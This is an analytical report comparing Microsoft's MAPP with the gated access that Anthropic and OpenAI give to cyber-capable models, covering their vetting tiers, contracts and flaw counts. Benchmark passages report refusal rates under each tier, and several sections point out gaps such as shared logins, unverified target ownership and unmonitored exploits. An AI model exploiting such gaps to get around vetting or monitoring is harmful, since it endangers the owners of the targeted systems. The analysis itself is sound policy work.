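Microsoft had previously removed members because of their legal position. It removed Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the United States put export controls on them. A year before removing Qihoo, Microsoft had named it one of MAPP's top contributors.

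The argument for vetting partners by the laws they are subject to starts with a Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021. It requires companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes how the ministry shares these reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's foreign intelligence service. If a programme member has to hand over what Microsoft tells it, its values hardly matter, because even a firm that signed its non-disclosure agreement sincerely would have to break either the agreement or the law. A developer can also check a statute much more easily than a firm's intentions.

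It is less clear whether the regulation covers what MAPP members learn from Microsoft. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), companies have two days to report flaws in the products they provide, while the rules only encourage other organisations to report. On this reading, an antivirus firm that hears about a Windows flaw has no duty to pass it on. Cary and Del Rosso think the duty seems to extend to other companies' code, and cite the regulators' suspension of Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source tool. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* takes the broadest view, that firms must report every flaw they discover, and adds that other laws oblige them to support state security.

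Even if the duty applies, the two-day deadline means that a firm told of a flaw 24 hours before the fix needn't report it until a day after the fix, when the flaw is already public. A firm with five days' notice would have to report it three days before the fix. The reporting duty is therefore a good reason to keep these firms out of the upper tiers, but a poor reason to cut their notice from 24 hours to six. The better reason for the cut is that officials might ask for the information early, and a firm in China may be unable to refuse.

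Informal ties make that worry more plausible. Twelve of the 19 Chinese members were also official "technical support units" for a database of software flaws that the Ministry of State Security runs, according to The Wire China. Ten of the twelve were in its top grade, which requires submitting at least 20 flaws a year, three of them critical. These members therefore had a standing relationship with an intelligence service that wants flaws, though this doesn't show that any of them passed on Microsoft's secrets.

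### The objection from fairness

Vetting firms by the laws they operate under penalises them for where they are based. Microsoft has publicly found only one member, DPTech, to have leaked, but the rule now restricts companies that nobody has shown to have done anything wrong. Mei Danowski, who researches China's security industry, told The Wire China that NSFOCUS and Venustech, two of the most criticised members, were long-established firms with large global businesses, and that choosing them was reasonable if they weren't on a sanctions list.

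The rule is also crude because it treats firms with different known links to the government alike. Alibaba and Baidu weren't among the twelve support units, yet they get the same treatment as Legendsec, which was, and whose parent company owned 13% of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. Microsoft could have weighed such facts firm by firm. A rule based on law also misses pressure that isn't written into law. One former member told Bloomberg in 2021 that many MAPP firms, not only Chinese ones, probably have at least informal ties to their own country's security services.

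Exclusion also has practical drawbacks. People in China use Windows too, and their antivirus products now get less help. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, thinks keeping Chinese firms in MAPP is still worthwhile because it gives the United States a better view of what China can do. Chinese researchers have also been among the world's best at finding flaws. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) describes how they dominated the leading hacking contests for years until their government stopped them from competing abroad in 2018.

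Microsoft's rule works better as a judgement about whether a firm can keep a secret, whatever it would prefer, than as a judgement about its character. A country's law is relevant evidence of whether firms there can keep secrets, though the objection is right that it is little evidence of their character. Keeping the firms in a lower tier also does them less harm than expulsion would. The rule would be fairer still if a firm could move up by showing that the legal duty doesn't apply to it, but the current rules offer no way to do this.

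Microsoft also had a commercial interest in how it treated Chinese members. In 2020 it said China accounted for about 2% of its sales, but Robert Potter, who runs a security firm that advises governments, argued that the hope of earning more there could influence what Microsoft shared. The company was suspicious of Chinese members by 2021 but did not restrict them until 2025.

### How far the comparison holds for AI models

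AI developers have the same difficulty tracing a leak as Microsoft, because many partners have the same access and the harm appears elsewhere. MAPP has had one confirmed leaker in 18 years, but that count includes only leaks that Microsoft detected, traced and announced, and Microsoft had an unusually good clue in 2012. A developer with several hundred partners can't infer from this record that misuse is rare.

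The biggest difference from AI model access is that Microsoft can't take back a document it has shared. When it removed DPTech from the programme, the firm stopped receiving warnings but could keep every file it already had. A partner usually uses an AI model on computers run by the developer or a cloud provider, so the developer can withdraw access within minutes and may be able to log what the partner asks the model. It still can't take back an exploit that the partner has already saved.

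A cyber-capable model could also do more damage than a MAPP leak. MAPP's warnings concern particular flaws in Microsoft's products, and a warning loses much of its value to an attacker once customers install the fix, which they are often slow to do. About 38% of critical Patch Tuesday exposures stay unpatched for more than five days, according to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, and attackers can now build a working exploit within hours. But those flaws at least have a fix, whereas a partner with a cyber-capable model can look for new flaws in anybody's software, including flaws that no one is working to fix.

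A flaw that a partner found with a model and then sold would also be harder to trace. Auriemma recognised the leaked code in 2012 because he had written part of it. In this case, the software's maker would have no original to compare the flaw with.

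## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with partners it had chosen. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven: three big cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four companies that make devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to over 40 other organisations without naming them there. It explained their selection only by saying that they build or maintain critical software infrastructure. They were to scan their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

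Security professionals outside this group could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program (CVP), a separate scheme that covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. Applicants whose legitimate work kept triggering refusals filled in a form, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Approval lifted the blocks on dual-use work such as writing exploits, but not on work with hardly any defensive use, such as writing ransomware.

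On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. They included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but Anthropic didn't say what those requirements were.

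On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from the newer Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 US organisations, many of them Glasswing members, use it again, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Reuters' source put Glasswing's membership at about 100, half the number expected after the June expansion. Either the source gave a rough figure or many of the new organisations hadn't yet met the security requirements.

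In August, Anthropic extended the model's results to many more people without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how companies on the Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan code they own and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic was also working with security vendors to run Mythos 5 inside their products. It reasoned that the worst risks arise when users can steer the model directly, which these users can't. Because they have no way to ask for an exploit, there is much less need to vet them. A dishonest customer could still upload someone else's code and receive a list of its flaws, so it matters how well Anthropic can tell who owns the code.

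On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the CVP into one programme with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anyone who did security work could then apply for a Mythos model. Glasswing's members moved into the top tier and didn't need new approval for the models they were already using.

### The three tiers

The table is based on Anthropic's support page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as it stood in early December. An API key is a code that lets a program log in to the model. Phishing-resistant login uses credentials that a fake website can't capture, such as those on a hardware key.

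| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Controls the applicant must attest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days. From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools and exploits | Organisations only | Phishing-resistant login, keys replaced every seven days, company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outbound connections, background checks |
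| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, the mass destruction of data or devices, and any request with a stated malicious purpose at every tier. It lets an organisation enrol up to 75 people for Red Team Access and up to 25 for Specialized Access. It also keeps participants' data to watch for misuse, with some exemptions.

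For the identity check, an individual shows a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, the applicant then describes its security work, attests to the controls and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence, which varies by type of applicant. A company with its own team of testers must show that it runs a security programme, for instance with a current certificate or a bug bounty scheme, at least a year old, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It must also name the team and its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and supply testers' certificates, published work or a redacted report. A penetration-testing firm needs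 one of four things: a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident responders, the right to assign numbers in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws, or a recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw. A small firm with none of these can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of one recent job. Anthropic says that meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

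For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth together with the US government. The applicant must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what work it can't do in the tier below.

A firm that wants to use the model to test clients' systems must also get separate approval for each service, because a tier covers only work on the organisation's own systems and its independent search for flaws. The firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may see only the finished product. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without this approval. The rule is sensible because otherwise one approved firm could pass the model's abilities on to customers nobody had vetted.

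Anthropic's software enforces some of the controls. In the developer console, an administrator can't activate either of the upper tiers until API keys are off, and if the organisation exceeds its user limit, everyone loses access until it is back within the limit. But the console doesn't show Anthropic whether a firm ran background checks on its testers or whether a client agreed to a test. Unless Anthropic checks these in some way it hasn't published, it relies on what the firm tells it.

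Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the most important step up in access is to Red Team Access, the middle tier. CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack, and Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that for a user outside the CVP, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) puts the model's success rate without safeguards at 67.6%. On this benchmark, a testing firm with Red Team Access therefore gets nearly all of the model's attacking ability without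 the joint review with the government that the top tier requires.

### What the criteria select for

Glasswing's June criterion for partners was how much harm an attack on their code could do. This measures how critical a partner is, so a careless or unscrupulous water company would meet it as easily as a good one. The unpublished security requirements presumably addressed carelessness.

None of Anthropic's published criteria concerns a firm's ethics. Anthropic doesn't ask whether an applicant has ever sold an unreported flaw, or what it would do if a buyer offered to pay for one. A few criteria do concern past conduct. According to Help Net Security, individual researchers may qualify for Defense Access if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. A testing firm's CVE credit shows that it found a flaw that was listed in the public catalogue, and usually that it reported the flaw.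 But one credit is enough, and nearly 100,000 CVE records came out in the first ten months or so of 2026, so a firm can meet this condition without a distinguished history. A firm that reported one flaw and sold others would also meet it. The background checks in the upper tiers cover a firm's employees, and the firm itself attests to them. Google, by contrast, says it looks into the ethical record of Fairwind applicants.

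Anthropic applied a broader test under an earlier set of safeguards, known as ASL-3. It exempted some users from its automatic blocks after manually vetting their legitimacy, security practices and compliance with its policies. The compliance check covered users' conduct, but only towards Anthropic.

Anthropic has changed its published position on offensive business. In late October, its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including that its main business fell outside defence. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because of the higher risk that they would pass on or repurpose the capabilities. It also considered whether the law could compel an applicant to give others access, the concern behind Microsoft's treatment of Chinese members in MAPP.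 Applied strictly, these criteria would exclude a company that sells hacking tools to governments.

By December, the list was no longer on the page, though Anthropic may still apply it in private. Anthropic now describes Red Team Access as being for firms "whose core work is offensive", which here means authorised testing. A company that sells exploits to a police force could describe its work in nearly the same words, and could well hold a CVE credit. Anthropic's reviewers might identify such a company, since they ask for a description of its work, but the published conditions alone wouldn't exclude it.

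The omission mattered less in April than it does now, because most of Glasswing's early partners were looking for flaws in their own products. Apple has a strong reason to fix flaws in its software, whatever its managers think about disclosure in general, because its customers would suffer if it didn't. This is close to Hardin's idea of trust resting on interest, and it allowed Anthropic to choose partners well without learning much about their values. But a penetration-testing firm works on other people's systems, so if it keeps quiet about a flaw, the harm falls on someone else. The October expansion therefore brought in the kind of partner whose values matter most, using criteria that reveal little about those values.

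Customers can also read too much into a firm's acceptance. Secure.com, a security vendor, advertised its entry into the CVP as "an independent read on how we operate" in *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic's published checks establish who a firm is and roughly what work it does, but Anthropic mostly takes the firm's word for how it operates. A customer who relied on Secure.com's acceptance would therefore be relying partly on Secure.com's own account of its operations.

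### The dispute over confidentiality

Glasswing's terms may have hindered responsible disclosure in its first weeks. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) reproduces a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that participants had signed a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from telling other organisations about critical flaws. He gave the example of a large hospital that uses Mythos to find a flaw but can't warn smaller hospitals that run similar software. He asked Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreement, and wanted OpenAI and other developers to allow the same sharing.

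Anthropic disputed part of this. A spokesperson said that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that the partners had asked for confidentiality, which Anthropic then wrote into their agreements, according to teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. The two accounts are compatible, because a company has reason to want secrecy about holes in its own products, and a clause in a longer contract is as binding as a separate NDA. Anthropic's answer doesn't show that partners were free to warn others.

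In May, Anthropic told partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that they could now share with regulators, others in their industry, open-source maintainers and the public. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to the letter. American Banker dates both to the same day, but teiss reported that Anthropic had begun telling partners the week before teiss published its story, so the change may already have been under way when the letter was sent.

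The change was right on balance, because the hospital in Gottheimer's example should be able to warn the others. But each partner must now judge whom to tell about an unfixed flaw and when, and telling too many people too early helps attackers. Leaks are also harder to trace. When only Anthropic and one partner knew about a flaw, an attack using it suggested that one of them was the source or that someone had found the flaw independently. Once the partner has legitimately told thirty other companies, any of them could also be the source.

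### What partners found and fixed

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. In October, Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic thought the true figure was at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey.

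The survey is based on 33 reports, and ETV Bharat notes that the organisations categorised their findings differently. If Glasswing had about 200 members by then, roughly one in six contributed to the published numbers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives a total of just over 9,300 patches so far, compared with some 135,000 flaws found by partners and by Anthropic's own scans. That is about 7%, but the reports are too inconsistent to support a precise rate.

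These figures are good evidence that many partners did the defensive work they agreed to do. But they can't show whether a partner also withheld a few flaws to sell, and neither can the reports that MAPP members send to Microsoft.

The gap between finding and fixing flaws creates its own risk. Even if partners had really issued five times as many patches, tens of thousands of known flaws would still have been open, each recorded in some company's bug tracker. A thief or dishonest employee who got into one of those trackers could find the flaws listed there without Mythos.

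Much more is public about open-source software, but Anthropic runs those scans itself, with outside security firms checking the results. The numbers therefore mostly show how well the developer follows its own norms. Anthropic's published disclosure policy, which normally gives a software maker 90 days before details come out, is likewise written for flaws that Anthropic discovers. The counts below are Anthropic's. Those for May disclosures and patches are taken from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and those for November from Anthropic (2026).

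| Open-source flaws, running totals | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those disclosed | 6% | 12% |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, harshly criticizes Glasswing's record in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000. The ledger also listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings Anthropic had withdrawn. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

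Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is unfair to Anthropic, because the findings are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any crash or hypothesis the model produced, before anyone has checked it. The dashboard also counts 629 patches, while the ledger marks 217 as fixed. Garrity's stronger point is about who checks the candidates. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidates, reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. If curl's experience is typical, volunteers will spend many hours on flaws that don't exist. But curl is one project, and when outside firms and Anthropic assessed 1,752 of the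 more serious candidates in May, 90.6% turned out to be real.

### Choosing defenders for a short head start

Anthropic justifies picking a few defenders partly by claiming that models like Mythos would spread soon whatever it did, perhaps to less careful developers. In May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. That ruled out a general release, but withholding the model from everyone risked the offensive overhang that differential access is meant to prevent. Anthropic therefore started with keystone defenders such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

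The obvious complaint is that a private company chose those few and said little about how. Gottheimer pointed in his letter to the "small, medium, and large" organisations that the launch had left out. In June, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected to the government's list of approved Mythos users, saying that "no one knows how these companies are picked" (quoted by Reuters). The same criticism would have been just as fair of Anthropic's choices in April.

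Anthropic also had business ties to some of the partners it chose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners, sell access to Claude through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got a tool that security vendors outside the programme did not. All five are sensible partners, and an independent panel would probably have picked most of them. Outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of the 40 or so partners Anthropic did not name, or find out which comparable firms it passed over.

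Urgency is a reasonable excuse for choosing partners in April without a public application process. Such a process would have used up part of the head start, and Anthropic didn't need detailed criteria to see that Microsoft's software is critical. Urgency is a weaker excuse for June, when Anthropic had two months' experience and was adding three times as many partners under requirements it didn't publish. Secrecy makes it harder for dishonest applicants to prepare, but knowing that a firm must use phishing-resistant login helps an impostor very little. Anthropic published its list of security controls in October and could probably have done so in June.

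The size of the head start is in dispute. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that more than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the government in June that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They wanted the restrictions on the models lifted, so they had a reason to play down the danger. If they were right, Glasswing's members had a smaller advantage than Anthropic believed, and the firms it left out lost less.

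Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The predicted timing looks right so far, or even a little late. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reported in May that OpenAI and the French startup Mistral were already offering what it called their Mythos counterparts to large organisations such as European banks, though this doesn't prove the models were equally capable. There was much better evidence by November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found serious flaws in Firefox even after Mozilla fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview in the spring, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was on general release.

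That makes two strong rivals, fewer than the "many" in the forecast. Neither has released its model without safeguards, which is what Anthropic feared most. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, and Google kept guardrails on the public version of Argon. The forecast has six months left, and Anthropic's worry would be borne out if even one developer released a comparable model without safeguards.

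The first partners therefore had roughly six months with Mythos before Anthropic opened it to applicants and Google released Argon. In that time they found far more flaws than anyone could fix. When Anthropic (2026) announced further help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects on 8 October, it acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A longer head start might not have helped much, because by then there were too few people to check reports and write patches. More partners would help if they brought such people, which is a fair argument for the wider access that began in October. But wider access also means that Anthropic has to judge many more firms, and it aims to do so within two days for most of them.

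## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and the Daybreak tiers

OpenAI aimed to admit large numbers of defenders almost from the beginning, whereas Anthropic began with a few chosen partners and only later took applications for its strongest models. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. By April it was expanding TAC to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

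OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 of the first organisations, mostly banks and security companies. Five of them, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, were also among the eleven partners Anthropic had named for Glasswing, so the two developers agreed on many of the obvious candidates. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and now calls the programme Daybreak Access.

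### How a company applies

Suppose a payments company wants to use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for security research, to attack its own servers and find weaknesses. According to OpenAI's overview of Daybreak, any employee can start the application inside OpenAI's product, but an administrator of the company's account has to approve and submit it. On the intake form, the company lists its details, a main contact, any existing relationship with OpenAI and the work it wants the model for. The person who submits the form then shows government-issued ID.

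Persona, a contractor that verifies identities, next emails the contact to carry out a know-your-business (KYB) check, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI then runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks".

Suitability is the only stage where OpenAI might consider a firm's values, and OpenAI has published very little about it. OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion favours firms whose work protects many others, which is evidence of usefulness but not of honesty. "Risk" could cover a history of selling security flaws, or little more than the country where a firm is based. OpenAI does say that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access.

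If the company passes, OpenAI decides whether it can have Blue, Red or both. The company's staff keep the ordinary model until an administrator switches access on for particular groups of users or a particular software project. This default is a useful safeguard. If the company has 5,000 employees and switches access on only for its 12 testers, a thief who steals a random employee's password will almost certainly get the ordinary model.

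Individuals can apply only for Blue, through a different route. They need a paid account with OpenAI's strictest login settings and a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the user's identity at login. When someone registers a key, it sends signed information about its model, so OpenAI can tell a hardware key from a credential stored on a phone. The identity check comes after this step and covers government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A member who later turns off the login settings can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

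Put together, the steps produce evidence of very different quality:

| Step | What it tests | What OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID and KYB | Identity | Persona's checks of documents and company details |
| Hardware key (individuals) | Security | Signed information from the key |
| Single sign-on (Red) | Security | Settings that the customer must enforce |
| Approved network addresses (GPT-6 Cyber) | Security | OpenAI's own systems, which can reject other addresses |
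| Intended use | Conduct | The applicant's description |
| Permission to test each target | Conduct | The applicant's word |
| Suitability | Unpublished | OpenAI's judgement |

Single sign-on lets employees reach every service through one company login, so the company can cut off a departing tester everywhere at once. It doesn't by itself stop phishing, since that login might still be a password and a texted code. In May, OpenAI let organisations simply attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A lone researcher with the weaker Blue tier therefore has to prove something that OpenAI was willing to take on trust from a company. OpenAI has some reason to trust companies more, since they have security teams and reputations to protect, but a stolen login at a company with Red access could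 do much more harm.

Identity checks can also fail when nobody is lying. By November, OpenAI had fixed a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected by it. It apologised and asked the account holders to reapply, but didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people who should never have had access.

### Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber

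| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reduced refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches | Hardware key for individuals |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, plus reduced refusals on stronger general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, for penetration testing and exploit development | Enforced single sign-on |
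| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that get separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber | As for Red, plus approved network addresses by default for software that calls the model |

Limiting which network addresses can use GPT-6 Cyber makes a stolen key much less useful, because the thief would also have to send requests from inside the customer's network. It doesn't prevent misuse by the customer's own employees, who are already inside that network.

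For offensive work, Blue barely differs from public access. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue helps with less advanced work, such as building a proof of concept for a published flaw, which the default model often refuses. As with Anthropic's Red Team Access, the important decision is whether to admit a firm to the tier that permits offensive work.

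One of OpenAI's examples of the difference was a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Someone who has those cookies can often get into the owner's accounts without a password. GPT-5.6 Sol refused under Blue, and GPT-5.6 Cyber complied.

In another example, from OpenAI's announcement in May, a user gave the web address of a live system and asked the model to run an exploit against it. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered a safer check. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack but tried it only on a local test system. The request contained no evidence that the live system's owner had agreed. Whoever approved the user's organisation was in effect trusting the user to choose legitimate targets.

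OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to be more cautious about a user's intent, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI also added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. These measures could catch a model that acts outside the agreed scope, or a user who gives an inconsistent account. They would be much less useful against a tester who lists a competitor's server among his own, because none of the steps OpenAI has published verifies who owns a target.

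### What an organisation signs

An organisation that joins accepts a Participant Addendum, which becomes part of its contract with OpenAI. At the start of the version used in August 2026, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not expect asking members about their identity and purpose to prevent all misuse. It claims that these steps, together with its other safeguards, lower the risk enough to offer stronger abilities to more defenders. It therefore makes sense to read the Addendum partly as a plan for dealing with members who break the rules.

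The customer first warrants that everything on its intake form is "true and correct in all respects", and it has to tell OpenAI about any material change. A false answer is a material breach, so OpenAI would only have to prove that the customer lied to get the model, not that anyone misused it. If a firm said it would test its own software and its staff then tested other people's, OpenAI could act on the form alone. The KYB check might expose a fake company, but OpenAI would discover a false purpose only through the firm's later use of the model or because someone disclosed it.

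Approved uses are "legitimate, defensive, and authorized" security work by the customer's own staff. The Addendum prohibits uses including unauthorised access, credential theft, destructive software and help for sanctioned organisations or known malicious hackers. It allows malware analysis, research and planning for authorised attacks, so long as the work doesn't target live systems without permission. If a customer breaks these terms, OpenAI has contractual grounds to end its access and can sue.

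The Addendum permits responsible disclosure but doesn't require customers to report the flaws they find, which is strange given how central disclosure is to the norms developers want partners to share. Suppose a research firm uses GPT-5.6 Cyber to find a flaw in a copy of a video-calling app running on its own computers, then sells the flaw to a broker that isn't under sanctions. The firm hasn't broken into anything. OpenAI could argue that the sale wasn't defensive, and would probably have a good case, but the firm could answer that it had no explicit duty to tell the app's maker.

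The credentials clause forbids customers from sharing their logins, or sharing or selling the model's abilities, without OpenAI's written consent, and makes them responsible for everything done through their logins. OpenAI might detect a shared login by unfamiliar addresses or odd working hours, but it would have more trouble detecting an approved employee who enters requests for a friend at another company.

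The same clause requires a customer to tell OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use, including misuse by its own staff. Of all the terms, this one depends most on the customer's values. Suppose a testing firm discovers that an employee used the model to break into a former employer's network. Reporting this might cost the firm $5 million, made up of $3 million in lost access and $2 million in claims. If the firm stays quiet and OpenAI finds out, it would lose $10 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence would cost $2 million on average, and it would cost less than reporting as long as that chance is below 50%. A firm that still reported the employee would give OpenAI evidence about its values that an application form could not. The Addendum does not promise leniency to firms that come forward quickly, though such a promise could make these reports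 more common.

OpenAI's broadest power is to take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, or add new conditions, and it doesn't have to prove a breach first. This lets it act immediately, without waiting for a court, if a partner's account starts scanning a power company. But an honest partner could lose access over a false alarm, and the Addendum sets out no appeal and no deadline for restoring it.

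OpenAI has no right to inspect a customer's systems. Its power to demand documents partly makes up for this, since it can ask a firm for its testing agreements and cut off the firm's access if it refuses. But the firm would choose what to send, much as members of Microsoft's early-warning programme chose which logs to hand over in 2021.

Finally, the customer indemnifies OpenAI, which means the customer covers what OpenAI has to pay others because of a violation, and the main contract's limits on liability don't apply. If a tester wrecked a hospital's records and OpenAI had to pay the hospital $40 million, the customer would owe OpenAI that amount plus reasonable legal fees, even if the main contract capped the customer's liability at a year's subscription. The wording also seems to cover a thief's use of the customer's login, which gives an honest but careless firm a strong reason to guard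 its login.

An uncapped indemnity works like a deposit that nobody has to pay in advance, and it has similar limits as a test of honesty. A bank with billions to lose fears it, but a consultancy with only $1 million can't pay a $40 million claim and may not worry much about the other $39 million. The indemnity also compensates OpenAI rather than the victim of an attack, such as a hospital, and it matters only if somebody traces the attack to the customer's login.

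Nearly all these remedies depend on OpenAI learning of misuse, through its own monitoring or from the customer or a victim. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it would closely monitor and supervise organisations in Red. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes an automated system that sends OpenAI misuse signals without revealing prompts. OpenAI generally requires this system for GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero data retention, whose use is harder to monitor. None of this monitoring would show OpenAI what a customer did with an exploit after saving it on its own computer.

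### When partners work for clients

An ordinary Daybreak member may use the models only for its own security. It can't sell testing as a service or build the models into a product. Firms that want to do either must join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI launched in June for security vendors, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

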